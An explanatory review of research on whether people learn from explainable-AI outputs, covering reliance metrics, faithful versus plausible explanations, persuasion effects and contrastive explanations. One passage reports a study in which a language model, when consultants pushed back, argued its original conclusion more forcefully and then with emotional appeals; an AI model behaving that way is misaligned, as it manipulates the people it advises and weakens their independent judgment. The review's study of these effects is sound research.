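# Whether people learn from a model's explanations: reconsidered decisions, lasting skill and new knowledge

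## What it means to learn from a model's reasons

Doctors, lenders and recruiters often have a recommendation from a machine-learning model when they make decisions. The model is a program that has learned patterns from many past cases, and it recommends an answer for the current one, such as whether a mole is cancerous or whether to grant a loan. The person usually makes the final decision, on the assumption that a person can catch the model's mistakes. Explainable AI is the field that tries to show people why a model gave its answer. One hope is that people who see the reasons will make better decisions and perhaps learn more.

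Suppose a doctor takes a mole in a photograph for a nevus, the ordinary harmless kind, but a model classifies it as melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. If the model gives only that label, the doctor has little besides the model's track record to help decide whether to change the diagnosis. If the model also gives a reason, such as that one half of the mole does not match the other, the doctor can look at the outline again and ask whether that is true and whether it matters. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) showed members of the public a reason like this one. The mole was a dysplastic nevus, which looks irregular but is benign, so the reason supported a wrong answer.

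The claim under test is that an explanation is what lets a person reconsider such a decision or learn something from the model. Some lay people expect this. In *A cold, technical decision-maker* (2020), a study of public attitudes to automated decisions, a Finnish participant thought that if a diagnosis came with its grounds, "Doctors might learn something, whether it's right or wrong", and a German participant feared that medical knowledge would be lost without explanations. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the claim with a child who has seen only big dogs and mistakes a very small one for a rat. The model advises "dog" and highlights the telling part of the picture, and the child sees that the animal has a dog's features on a smaller scale.

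A rival view is that explanations persuade more than they inform, because a reason makes the model look competent and people then follow the model whether it is right or wrong. Another view is that people can learn from explanations, but only when they have to work with them.

### A better decision, a lasting skill, a discovery

The child in the example identifies this animal correctly but may still need help to recognise the next small dog, and zoologists have learned nothing new. Arguments about explanations often fail to distinguish between a correct decision, a lasting skill and new knowledge, and each needs to be measured separately.

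A person's immediate decisions improve if they get more cases right with the model's help than without it. In the usual experiment, people decide alone, see the model's recommendation, and decide again. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on how people rely on such advice and found this sequence in 20 of them. Without the first answer, a researcher cannot know whether a person who ended up right followed the model or already knew the answer. But Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, point out that many real jobs include no separate first decision, and that people may anchor on an answer they have already given.

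What happens between the two answers is reconsideration: the person reviews the decision after seeing that the model disagrees, whether or not the decision then changes. A count of changed answers therefore misses some of it. In an eye-tracking study of 76 dermatologists, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, disagreement with the system went with more fixations of the eye, a sign of greater mental effort. The outcome to hope for is selective reliance, which means following the model where it is right and overriding it where it is wrong. Over-reliance means following it where it is wrong. Schemmer and colleagues measure selective reliance with two ratios:

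- of the cases where the person was at first wrong and the model right, the share in which the person switched to the right answer;
- of the cases where the person was at first right and the model wrong, the share in which the person held firm.

Lasting skill means performing better on new cases after the model's help is removed. To measure it, a study has to test people without the model, on cases they have not seen, and compare them with a group that practised without explanations. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) uses "learning" in this sense, to mean improvement in a person's own decision-making, and includes a group with no AI support.

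Some experiments that resemble tests of skill don't isolate it. In one arm of their experiment, Xu and colleagues hid the model's output and asked people to decide again about the same image, so people could answer correctly by remembering the advice. Maron, Utikal and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effect on Dermatologists’ Accuracy*, looked for a learning effect between two batches of images but showed the model's output with both. An improvement would show that doctors had become better at using the model, not necessarily at reading moles.

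Discovery is knowledge about the world that experts lacked, that someone reached through a model, and that others then confirmed without the model. *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2023) lists knowledge discovery as a use of explanations separate from help with decisions. Evidence of discovery, which has no test score, has to show that specialists did not already know the finding and that an experiment, a proof or new data supports it. A student who learns from a model that melanomas tend to be asymmetric has gained a skill but has not made a discovery, because dermatologists have long taught that rule.

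### The kinds of explanation

In these studies, an explanation is anything that people see as the reason for a model's output. The most common kind in experiments is feature attribution, which scores how much each input contributed to a prediction. For a loan, it might show that two missed payments raised the estimated risk of default and a steady income lowered it. SHAP, a popular method, treats the inputs as players in a cooperative game and divides the result among them. Schemmer and colleagues used another method, LIME, when they asked people to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. LIME highlighted words to show how strongly each had moved the model's prediction and in which direction.

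Similarly, a saliency map marks the regions of a picture that most affected a prediction. Grad-CAM, the method that Xu and colleagues used, lays a heat map over the photograph of the mole.

Other explanations consist of similar cases, and the details of the display matter a good deal. Xu and colleagues showed three photographs from the model's training data that resembled the mole, all with the label the model had predicted, so every example supported the model's answer. Chen and colleagues instead showed two similar training cases, each with the model's prediction and the true answer, so people could see whether the model had been wrong on cases like the one they were judging.

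A written rationale gives the reason in sentences. Xu and colleagues used GPT-4V, a language model that also accepts images, to write rationales as short bullet points following a standard melanoma checklist (asymmetry, border, colour and so on).

All of these can be unilateral, meaning they support the model's answer without comparing it with an alternative. A contrastive explanation gives reasons why the answer is P rather than Q, where Q is what the person would probably have chosen. This alternative is called the foil. For the doctor above, the explanation would describe how this mole differs from the nevus the doctor had in mind. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* compares foils predicted by a system, entered by the person or picked at random.

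### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is faithful if it describes what produced the model's output, and plausible if a reader finds it convincing, whether or not it is faithful. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) credits this distinction to Jacovi and Goldberg (2020).

The written rationales in the mole experiment show that an explanation can be plausible without being faithful. An image classifier made the diagnosis. The researchers then gave GPT-4V the photograph and the diagnosis and told it to explain the reason for that diagnosis, even when the diagnosis was wrong. GPT-4V had no access to the classifier's workings, so its text could be plausible but could not report what had driven the output. Three dermatologists scored the explanations for how accurately they fitted the image and how much they would support a diagnosis. Both are sensible checks,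 but neither measures faithfulness.

*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) notes that a language model can give a wrong answer with a faithful explanation, one that accurately reflects how it reached that answer. Such an explanation can be very useful. If a heat map highlights a ruler lying beside the mole, the doctor has good reason to set the recommendation aside, whereas a fluent paragraph about irregular borders would have hidden the problem.

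Researchers can rarely observe faithfulness directly, so they look for its effects. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that when a language model explains its own answers, the explanations help other models predict what it will do. For the best models, the explanations corrected roughly a third of the wrong predictions. They therefore carry information about the model, though most of the errors remained.

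How much an explanation's faithfulness matters depends on the goal. An unfaithful rationale might still teach a beginner something true about moles, since the checklist is sound. But someone hoping to learn a pattern that only the model has found needs an explanation that describes that pattern. *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (2022) argues that even then, people who have no intuitions about the task will improve their understanding of the model but not of the task.

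### Why agreement with the model is not learning

An example shows what can go wrong when researchers count how often people follow a model. In a set of 100 yes-or-no cases, the model is right on 80 and the person, working alone, is right on 70. Both are right on 60, only the model on 20, only the person on 10, and neither on 10. Because each case has only two possible answers, they agree on the 70 cases where both are right or both are wrong, and disagree on the other 30.

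If the person changes no answers where they and the model agree, their final score is 60, plus the number of times they switch among the 20 cases where only the model is right, plus the number of times they keep their own answer among the 10 where only they are right.

| What the person does | Switches when only the model is right (of 20) | Holds firm when only the person is right (of 10) | Final answers matching the model | Final answers that are right |
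|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never defers | 0 | 10 | 70 | 70 |
| Always defers | 20 | 0 | 100 | 80 |
| Selects perfectly | 20 | 10 | 90 | 90 |
| Sees explanation A | 16 | 7 | 89 | 83 |
| Sees explanation B | 18 | 1 | 97 | 79 |

With explanation A, the person rejects 4 right recommendations and 7 wrong ones, and so gets three more cases right than by always following the model. With explanation B, the person rejects 2 right recommendations and 1 wrong one, and gets one fewer right than by always following it. Yet B looks more successful when measured by agreement (97 against 89) or by changes of mind (27 of the 30 disagreements against 19). Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, eight reported a measure of agreement and eight a measure of switching. They note that neither measure shows whether people were right to follow the advice. Questionnaires are not a substitute for measuring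 this. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), how much people said they relied on a system accounted for only about 18% of the variation in how often they followed it.

B has a further problem. The person switches in 18 of the 20 cases where the model is right and in 9 of the 10 where it is wrong. Both rates are 90%, so the explanation has not helped the person tell good advice from bad. Even so, the person's score rises from 70 to 79. Anyone who switches at the same rate *p* in both kinds of disagreement can expect a score of 70 + 10*p*, which rises towards 80 as the person defers more often.

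Higher accuracy therefore doesn't prove that people rely on the model selectively either. Schoeffer and colleagues derive a similar result for people who see the recommendation from the start. If the model is right 70% of the time and people can't tell when, following half its recommendations makes them right 50% of the time on average, following seven in ten makes them right 58% of the time, and following all of them makes them right 70% of the time. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) separates what people lose by relying too much or too little from what they lose by failing to tell cases apart.

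How helpful an explanation looks also depends on how often the model's recommendations are right. Xu and colleagues gave each member of the public ten right recommendations and two wrong ones, so someone who always deferred would have been right ten times out of twelve. In the hotel-review experiment half the recommendations were wrong, so always deferring would have been no better than chance. The same explanation, with the same effect on people, could look helpful in the first setting and useless in the second.

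Maron and colleagues' data come close to the invented figures. Twelve dermatologists each classified about a hundred images of moles, first alone and later with a 2019 classifier's output and confidence but no explanation. Doctor and classifier were both right on 55% of images, only the classifier on 27%, only the doctor on 10%, and neither on 8%. The doctors switched in 46% of the cases where only the classifier was right and in 39% of those where only they were right. With so few doctors, that gap is weak evidence that they could tell when to switch. Their accuracy rose from 65.0% to 73.6%, while the classifier alone reached 81.9%. To improve on this, an explanation would have to widen the gap between the two switching rates, as explanation A does with 80% and 30%.

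Even explanation A shows only that the person's current decision improved. To test for lasting skill, one would take the model away and give the person 100 new cases of the same difficulty. A score of 70 would mean the person had gained no lasting skill.

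## The case that explanations are how people learn from models

People tried to learn from programs' explanations well before today's machine-learning models existed. MYCIN, a research program of the 1970s, diagnosed blood infections using rules its developers had written, and it could list the rules behind a diagnosis. A later program, GUIDON, used those rules to teach medical students. The students were learning what human experts had put into the program, but a machine-learning model finds patterns in data, so its explanations could include something no expert knows.

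### Early statements of the claim

Samek, Wiegand and Müller (2017), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, gave four main reasons for wanting explanations: to verify a system, improve it, learn from it and comply with the law. On learning, they wrote that a system trained on millions of examples may pick up "patterns in the data which are not accessible to humans", who can learn from only a limited number of examples. Explanations would let people extract that knowledge. They went further about science, arguing that "only models which are explainable are useful in this domain" because physicists, chemists and biologists want to find the laws of nature, not just to predict some quantity.

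Their example of learning came from the board game Go. DeepMind's program AlphaGo won a game against the top player Lee Sedol with a move that the Go expert Fan Hui called "not a human move". Samek and colleagues wrote that professional players had "certainly" taken up the program's new strategies since then, but gave no evidence. The example also fits their argument poorly, because anyone who learned from the move did so without an explanation. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Samek and Müller, 2019) acknowledged that AlphaGo did not explain the move, whose purpose became clear only from later play.

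*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) argues more narrowly that people need explanations when nobody can fully specify the problem, and so nobody can list everything to test the system for. A program that sorts mail by postal code needs no explanation, because people have studied the problem well enough to trust the results. In science, however, the paper argues that we have no complete way of stating what knowledge is, so "the best we can do is ask for explanations we can convert into knowledge". On this account, people still have to turn the explanation into knowledge themselves.

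The idea soon had a standard label, "explain to discover". In *Peeking Inside the Black-Box*, a survey based on 381 papers, Adadi and Berrada (2018) listed it as one of four motives for explainable AI, alongside explaining to justify, to control and to improve. They described asking for explanations as a way to learn new facts, and hoped that AlphaGo Zero, AlphaGo's successor, would one day explain its strategies. They would not be surprised if explainable models eventually taught people hidden laws of biology, chemistry and physics. They also reported an objection from Peter Norvig, a research director at Google, who noted that people are not very good at explaining their own decisions and argued that one can judge a system by watching its outputs over time. That method would show how far to trust a model, but it would be less useful to someone who wanted to know what the model had found.

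Researchers have since taken up the claim for models that outperform people. *Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game* (2023) examines how explaining such a model could teach people to play better, and *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) pursues the same aim in chess. *Properties and Challenges of LLM-Generated Explanations* (2024) distinguishes students, who want to learn what others already know, from researchers, who want to find something new. Simplified explanations often help students but can also mislead them, whereas researchers are likely to be experts who can judge whether to accept a new theory. In *Position* (2024), Biecek and Samek argue that incompatible goals have slowed the field. They want more methods for questioning models, which they take to include finding bugs in faulty models and extracting knowledge from good ones.

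### The argument step by step

A model can train on more cases than a doctor will see in a career, and it may pick up patterns too faint to notice in a few hundred patients. Samek and Müller suggest that such patterns might include unknown associations between genes and diseases or between chemical compounds and the properties of materials. They argue that in the sciences, knowing which features a model uses is often more important than the prediction. This is why scientists long preferred linear models, which multiply each input by a weight and add up the results, so that anyone can read the pattern off the weights.

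A doctor who disagrees with an unexplained label can follow it or ignore it. In Maron and colleagues' data, when the doctor and the classifier disagreed and one was right, it was the classifier 73% of the time. A doctor who knew only that figure would do best to switch to the classifier's answer every time, but the label wouldn't show them what they had missed. A confidence score helps separate safer recommendations from riskier ones, but it doesn't show the doctor where to look either.

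By contrast, the doctor can check a reason against the photograph. Suppose the reason passes this check in 80% of the disagreements where the classifier is right and in 30% of those where the doctor is right. When the reason passes, the chance that the classifier is right rises from 73% to 88%. When it fails, the chance drops to 44%, and the doctor should keep the original diagnosis. A doctor who followed this policy would be right on about 84 images in 100, compared with 82 for always deferring. The gain is small because always deferring to a strong classifier already works well. There would be no gain if reasons for wrong recommendations passed as often as reasons for right ones, because the chance that the classifier is right would then stay at 73% whether the reason passed or failed.

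Checking an explanation can expose a fault in the model. Samek and Müller describe a prize-winning image classifier that recognised horses partly by a copyright watermark that appeared on many of the horse photographs. The competition's organisers had overlooked the watermarks for years, yet an explanation of a single prediction could have revealed the problem. Samek and colleagues describe a model of pneumonia risk that had learned that patients with asthma and heart problems were less likely to die than healthy people. This was true in the data because hospitals supervised those patients closely, but treating them as low-risk would have led to deaths. A doctor who saw the rule would spot the error at once. However, the doctor would be correcting the model with existing medical knowledge, and would learn about the model but not about pneumonia.

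A person learns about the task only if the explanation exposes a fault in their own view. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a review of the psychology behind explainable AI, lists two relevant hypotheses. One is that explanations help people notice conflicts between what they observe and their mental model, meaning their working picture of how something behaves. The other is that people revise a belief only if the explanation lets them construct an alternative mental model. For example, a doctor who thinks a mole is harmless may accept that its two halves don't match but keep the diagnosis, because some harmless moles are irregular too. To change the diagnosis, the doctor needs to see how melanoma explains the mole's other features as well as the mismatch.

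The last step is that people can apply a reason to the next case. The label "melanoma" applies to one photograph, whereas "one half does not match the other" describes something to look for in every mole. This step requires more from the person than the earlier ones. Doshi-Velez and Kim distinguish local explanations, which give the reasons for one decision, from global ones, which describe patterns across the whole model. They suggest that a person who has to justify a decision may need a local explanation, and a scientist a global one. A heat map over one mole is local and contains no general rule, so to learn from it, a doctor has to compare many such maps and work out what they have in common.

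### What psychology adds

Advocates often compare the model to a teacher. Samek and Müller call explanations an inevitable part of human learning and give the example of a teacher explaining a solution to a student. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017), a review of social science research, finds that, more broadly, people look for explanations to form a stable model of someone or something that they can use for prediction and control, and to reconcile contradictions in what they know.

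The best-known experiments, however, study people who produce explanations themselves and learn more by doing so, which psychologists call the self-explanation effect. In *Self-Explanations* (1989), Chi, Bassok and colleagues asked students to talk aloud while they studied worked examples of mechanics problems, and then gave them problems to solve. The students who solved more had explained the examples to themselves, working out when each step applied and how it followed from the principles in the text. The weaker students explained little, misjudged how well they understood, and later relied heavily on the examples. By itself, this finding could simply mean that good students tend to explain more.

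Later studies dealt with that problem by assigning people to explain or not. In *Promoting transfer* (2006), Rittle-Johnson taught children aged 8 to 11 about mathematical equivalence, the idea that the two sides of an equation must have the same value. She asked only some of them to explain. Those children were better at remembering a correct procedure and at applying it to unfamiliar problems, whether she had taught them the procedure or left them to invent one. But they improved no more than the others on a separate test of concepts.

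To study how explaining might have this effect, Williams and Lombrozo (2010), in *The role of explanation in discovery and generalization*, showed adults pictures of imaginary robots of two types. An obvious feature correctly sorted most of the robots, and a subtler one sorted all of them. People who had to explain why each robot belonged to its type were more likely to find the subtler rule than people who described the robots, thought aloud or studied as they liked. Those who described the robots remembered more of the details. Explaining seems to make people look for a rule that covers every case, which is what a doctor would need to recognise the next mole. In Sparks (2013), *Students Can Learn by Explaining, Studies Say*, Williams similarly observes that students can often state facts but cannot apply what they learned from a mathematics problem to a similar one in chemistry.

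These results only partly support the claim about models. The students and children did the explaining themselves, whereas a doctor who reads a model's rationale receives a finished explanation. *Using Learning Theories to Evolve Human-Centered XAI* (Cortiñas-Lorenzo and Doherty, 2023) argues that designers should treat AI explanations as learning material, but it notes that producing an explanation can teach more than receiving one, and that people who receive one may feel they understand when they don't. A defender of the claim can reply that a model's reason may prompt people to do their own explaining, and Miller cites work by Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo which found that even a failed attempt to explain can improve understanding. The view that people learn only when they have to work with an explanation starts from the same experiments.

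Explaining can also hinder learning. Cortiñas-Lorenzo and Doherty cite a 2013 study by Williams, Lombrozo and Rehder in which it did so when the material contained misleading regularities, because people overgeneralised from a pattern that had exceptions. Models can pick up misleading regularities too, as the horse watermarks show. A teacher normally knows which rules are sound and can adapt an explanation to what the student already knows, but most explanations in experiments with models are the same for every reader.

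### When a better model contradicts a physician

In medicine, the claim addresses a practical problem. A model that is more accurate than a physician must sometimes disagree with the physician's diagnosis, and it can correct the diagnosis only when it does.

Marwaha, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *The Paradox of Dissonant Predictions*, argue that physicians do not know how to use information that conflicts with their beliefs, even when it would lead them to the right answer. They suggest this may be one reason why physicians' use of good algorithms remains patchy. Evidence from radiology fits their account. According to *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) found that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average, even though they saw precise figures such as the probability of pneumonia. The radiologists gave the predictions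 too little weight. They also overlooked that the model's information overlapped with their own, so they could mistake agreement for an independent second opinion.

Marwaha and colleagues conclude that an algorithm has to change physicians' minds when they are wrong, so accurate recommendations alone are not enough. They call for rethinking how developers design algorithms, how physicians train, and how physicians and algorithms work together. One approach they consider promising is a structured interaction protocol, which sets the steps of the exchange between physician and algorithm. Someone who believes in explanations might design a protocol in which the physician commits to a diagnosis, sees the model's reason for a different one, and checks that reason before deciding. Under any protocol, however, the algorithm cannot identify when the physician is wrong, and a method that changed physicians'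 minds in every disagreement would amount to always deferring to the algorithm.

### What the view predicts

If explanations are how people learn from models, people who see them should do better than people who see the same recommendations without them. Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed tests of this kind, in which researchers judge an explanation by whether it helps people find errors or new facts. They also suggested comparing these with a baseline of explanations written by people.

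If people learn from a model's explanations, then explanations should help them judge when to rely on the model in immediate decisions. If an explanation makes people switch to the model's answer more often whether that answer is right or wrong, that fits the rival view that explanations mainly persuade.

If explanations build lasting skill, people who practised with them should outperform people who practised with the model's answers alone. Outperforming people who had no help would be weaker evidence, since the improvement might have come from the answers.

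For discovery, specialists must be able to confirm a finding without the model, and the explanation must have helped them reach it. If the model's predictions alone would have led them to the same result, as the later play did with AlphaGo's move, the finding would show that people can learn from models but not that they need explanations to do so.

The view also implies that explanations help most when people can check them. *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* reports that the benefit depends largely on whether an explanation lets people verify the model's output. A dermatologist can look again at the edge of a mole that an explanation points to, but a lender who reads that an applicant's income raised the estimated risk cannot yet know whether the applicant will default.

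## The cases that explanations persuade, and that only effort teaches

A doctor gains from checking a model's reason only if reasons for wrong diagnoses fail the check more often than reasons for right ones. Some critics doubt that this happens often, because people can find an argument for a wrong answer as convincing as one for a right answer. Others think that people could learn a good deal from a model, but not by reading a finished answer and explanation.

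### Explanations as arguments

Most explanation methods start from the model's answer and look for whatever supports it. If a model labels a genuine hotel review as fake, LIME highlights the words that pushed it towards "fake", and the result looks much like the highlighting on a review that really is fake. *Dissenting Explanations* (Reingold, Shen and Talati, 2023) compares the reader to a judge in court, who should hear more than one side. It separates explanations that prove an answer from those that only support it. A route through a maze proves that the maze has a solution, because anyone can trace it, whereas highlighted words cannot prove that someone invented a review. The paper cites maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues in which explanations reduced over-reliance.

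When people cannot check an explanation, they have to judge it by how it reads. A fluent, detailed explanation suggests competence, but a language model can write one for almost any answer. According to the persuasion view, explanations will make people more likely to agree with the model whether it is right or wrong.

*Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin) studied how far experts go along with such arguments. Fifty specialists in causal inference, the statistics of cause and effect, analysed data with an AI agent and then made a policy recommendation. For four decisions in the analysis, and again for the final recommendation, the agent made the best honest case for one of two defensible options, chosen by coin flip. In the four analytical decisions, the specialists chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. When the researchers later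 asked them to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer.

A coin flip decided which option the agent argued for, so the strength of its argument had nothing to do with which option was better. But the specialists received the recommendation and the argument together, so the trial cannot show how much of the effect came from the argument. To find that out, an experiment has to give some people only the recommendation.

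### What an explanation adds to a recommendation

Until about 2020, experiments seemed to show that explanations improved people's decisions. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, 2020) noticed that in all of these experiments the model was more accurate than the people. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people working alone were right 51% of the time, the model 87%, and people with its help 75%. Explanations could have contributed to that improvement just by making people defer to the model more often, and people who always deferred would have been right 87% of the time.

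Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the model were about equally good. Crowd workers judged whether 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews were positive or negative, with a model that was right on 84% of them. Others answered 20 questions from the American law school admission test (LSAT), with a model that was right on 65%. Of the 1,626 people in the study, some worked alone, some saw the model's recommendation and its confidence, and the rest also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation was either words that LIME highlighted or a phrase that a researcher picked. For the LSAT, a researcher wrote a short argument for each possible answer, in the same tone for right and wrong answers. Workers earned a bonus for accuracy above 90% on the reviews, which they could not reach by always following the model.

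People judging beer reviews were right 82% of the time without help and 89% when they saw only the model's recommendation and confidence, which made them more accurate than the model alone. When the words behind the model's answer were highlighted too, they were right 88% of the time. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any of the three tasks. On beer reviews and the LSAT, explaining the model's answer made people more accurate when the model was right but less accurate when it was wrong, so the two effects roughly cancelled out.

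This was a hard test for explanations, because the confidence score already gave people much of what they might have hoped to get from one. In each set, the model was wrong on seven of the 25 reviews on which it was least confident, and on one of the other 25.

Poor explanations also seem an unlikely cause. The researchers' own phrases did not lead to significantly better decisions than LIME's highlights, even though 70% of the people who saw them with beer reviews found the model's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence.

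Book reviews were a partial exception. When the model was wrong about one, people who saw its explanation did about 5% better than people who saw only its confidence. Most people could judge those reviews correctly without help, and everyone learned after each review whether they had been right. Bansal and colleagues suspect that people noticed the model's obvious mistakes and started to rely on it less. If so, explanations persuade less when people can see that the answer is wrong.

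One would expect written rationales to persuade more than highlighted words, which are a rather weak form of argument. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment in which 228 evaluators made 3,002 decisions on whether to advance 48 early-stage innovations. Some worked alone, some saw an AI recommendation, and some saw the recommendation with a written rationale. Those with AI help were 19% more likely to decide as the AI recommended, especially when it recommended rejection. Both groups with AI help made better decisions than those who worked alone, but adding rationales made evaluators more likely to follow the recommendation without improving their decisions further.

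A 2026 version of the paper is less favourable to rationales. *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) quotes its finding that bare recommendations improved decisions and rationales did not. Evaluators who read rationales were especially likely to follow recommendations to reject, so they turned down more of the proposals that an expert panel wanted to advance. The paper attributes this to "substituting persuasive text for independent verification". *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a summary of the research by the company Okoone, puts agreement with the AI at roughly 75% both with and without rationales, and at 54% among people who worked alone. If those rounded figures are right, the rationales changed which recommendations people followed more than how many. The benchmark was the opinion of four experts, so a "wrong" rejection is one the experts disagreed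 with, and the innovation might still have failed.

Other recent evidence is weaker than it first appeared. SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026) describes experiments by Ruth Cohen and colleagues. People caught a model's mistakes 16.2% of the time after reading a fluent explanation, and 37.5% of the time after seeing only the model's estimate of its chance of being right. The researchers first called this the "Persuasion Paradox". In August 2026 they removed the word "persuasion" from the paper and reported that the four kinds of support differed in how often people caught errors, but that the differences fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.055). They now conclude that no single kind of support works best for every task.

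*Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) tracked the eye movements of people who plan nurses' shifts. Participants given explanations looked more at the explanation and less at the shift plan they were deciding about. They accepted no more of the advice than before and were no more confident. This fits the idea that people read explanations instead of checking, but not the prediction that explanations always make them agree more.

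### A second model that disagrees

If the problem is that people hear only one side, hearing the other side should help. Reingold and colleagues tested this by asking people to classify hotel reviews as genuine or fake. They trained two models on the same data and selected 20 reviews on which the models disagreed. The main model was right on 12 of them.

All 178 participants saw the main model's predictions. One group saw nothing else, and another also saw the words that supported each prediction. A third group saw those words and then the second model's opposite prediction, with the words that supported it. The last group saw words for and against each prediction, all from the main model.

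The researchers measured over-reliance as the share of the eight wrong predictions that a person agreed with. It was significantly lower among people who saw the second model's case than among people who saw only the main model's case (p < 0.001) or words for and against from the main model alone (p = 0.009). Readers therefore seem to respond to the disagreement between the two models, and not just to evidence on both sides. Reingold and colleagues had also expected people to agree with wrong predictions more often when they saw a single explanation than when they saw a bare prediction, but they reported no such increase, which counts against the simplest form of the persuasion view.

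The second model's case did not make people more accurate. A separate group who judged the reviews without any model were right 61% of the time, and none of the four kinds of help changed that significantly. The drop in over-reliance means that people rejected more of the 8 wrong predictions, which gained them right answers. If accuracy stayed the same, they must have lost about as many by also rejecting more of the 12 right predictions.

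People's agreement with the main model supports this reading. On a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means complete agreement, it was 0.34 for people who saw a single explanation, 0.12 for people who had no model, and close to 0.12 for people who saw both models' cases. The dissent apparently cancelled the main model's influence without teaching people when to trust it. This did them no harm on these reviews, because the main model was right only 60% of the time. Across the full range of reviews it was right 87% of the time, so people who ignored it would usually have done worse.

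### When the explanation clashes with a belief

Explanations can do harm without making people more compliant. *The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It* (Wan, Belo and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment at a public employment service in the European Union, where counsellors must assess each newly unemployed person's risk of staying out of work for a year or more. A model gave them a risk score and a rating of low, medium or high, which they could keep or change. At three job centres, 79 counsellors also saw six features that, according to SHAP, had influenced the rating. At three others, 77 saw only the score and the rating. The researchers later compared the final assessments with what happened to the jobseekers.

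The model tended to associate a college education with a higher risk of long-term unemployment. The counsellors seemed to believe the opposite, since those without explanations tended to lower the risk ratings of college-educated people. In the 5,728 cases where the model predicted high risk, counsellors with explanations were 3.5 percentage points less accurate than those without when college education was not among the features shown, and about 14 points less accurate when it was. Most of the additional loss of accuracy came in cases where they changed the rating.

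Wan and colleagues think the explanation drew the counsellors' attention to the one feature they disputed and away from everything else. They did not measure attention. With only six job centres, other differences between the centres could also explain part of the result. They also point out that a counsellor's belief could improve decisions if it captured something the model had missed.

These counsellors were not too easily persuaded. The explanation showed them that the model counted a college education against the jobseeker, but gave them no reason to think this was right. They also never found out which of their assessments had been wrong. Wan and colleagues recommend telling people why the model learned such a pattern, taking their existing beliefs into account, letting them argue the point, and showing them their own mistakes and the model's.

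### Learning takes work

People who think that learning takes effort accept much of this evidence but explain it differently, arguing that someone who already has an answer has little reason to work one out. Harvard's engineering school describes research by Zana Buçinca and colleagues in which people accepted wrong suggestions even when they could have decided correctly alone. Researchers have seen over-reliance in doctors too. These people had the knowledge they needed but did not use it, so more information would not necessarily have helped.

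Cortiñas-Lorenzo and Doherty note that people often ignore AI explanations and prefer simple ones that take little thought. They also note that explanations that help people learn do not always satisfy them. A designer who asks users which explanation they like best may therefore choose one that teaches them little.

The ICAP framework, which Michelene Chi developed with Ruth Wylie after her work on self-explanation, ranks learning activities by what the learner does. The name stands for interactive, constructive, active and passive. Passive learners only take in material, for example by listening to a lecture. Active learners do something with it, such as underlining a sentence, but add nothing of their own. Constructive learners produce something the material did not contain, such as an explanation in their own words. Interactive learners do this with a partner, and each builds on what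 the other has said. The framework predicts that people learn least from passive activities and most from interactive ones.

By this ranking, a doctor who reads why a model has diagnosed melanoma is learning passively. Tracing the mole's border on the screen would be active. Writing down a diagnosis and a reason before seeing the model's, then working out why the two differ, would be constructive. Discussing the case with the system, with each responding to the other's points, would be interactive. In nearly all the experiments above, people could finish the task just by reading, so those experiments hardly test what happens when people have to do more. Gajos and Mamykina, and later Buçinca and colleagues, tested whether people learn more when they do more than read.

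People who make the effort to question a model may get more persuasion instead of the kind of exchange that Chi and Wylie had in mind. MIT Sloan reports on a study, based on a log of 4,339 prompts, of consultants who questioned a language model's suggestions. When they asked for justification or pushed back, the model produced more forceful arguments for its original conclusion, with more statistics and information. If they persisted, its replies used more emotional appeals.

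Requiring effort also has drawbacks. Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* reports that in routine decisions and consumer products, people usually abandon systems that make them think, however much those systems improve their decisions. In the Harvard research, people already inclined to reason things through gained most from designs that forced them to think. Such designs may do little for the people who rely on the model most.

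### Explaining the difference from the reader's own answer

The argument for contrastive explanations is that even a willing reader needs reasons relevant to the choice they are making. A doctor who suspects an irregular but benign mole needs to know what would distinguish it from melanoma, not everything that is typical of melanoma.

Some invented figures show why the difference matters. Suppose the doctor puts the chance of melanoma at 20% and considers a dysplastic nevus the only alternative. The model's explanation says that the mole is asymmetric, as 80% of melanomas are. This is weaker evidence than it sounds if 60% of dysplastic nevi are asymmetric too, because asymmetry then multiplies the odds of melanoma by only 80/60 and raises the chance from 20% to 25%. If the mole also has a feature found in 30% of melanomas but only 3% of dysplastic nevi, that feature alone would multiply the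 odds by ten and raise the chance from 20% to 71%.

A unilateral explanation could mention either feature, or both, without showing the reader which one should change the diagnosis. Even a true and faithful explanation could mislead by leaving out how common the feature is under the alternative. A contrastive explanation would pick out the rarer feature if the system correctly identified the alternative the doctor had in mind. If it compared melanoma with some other condition instead, it might highlight a difference the doctor had never doubted.

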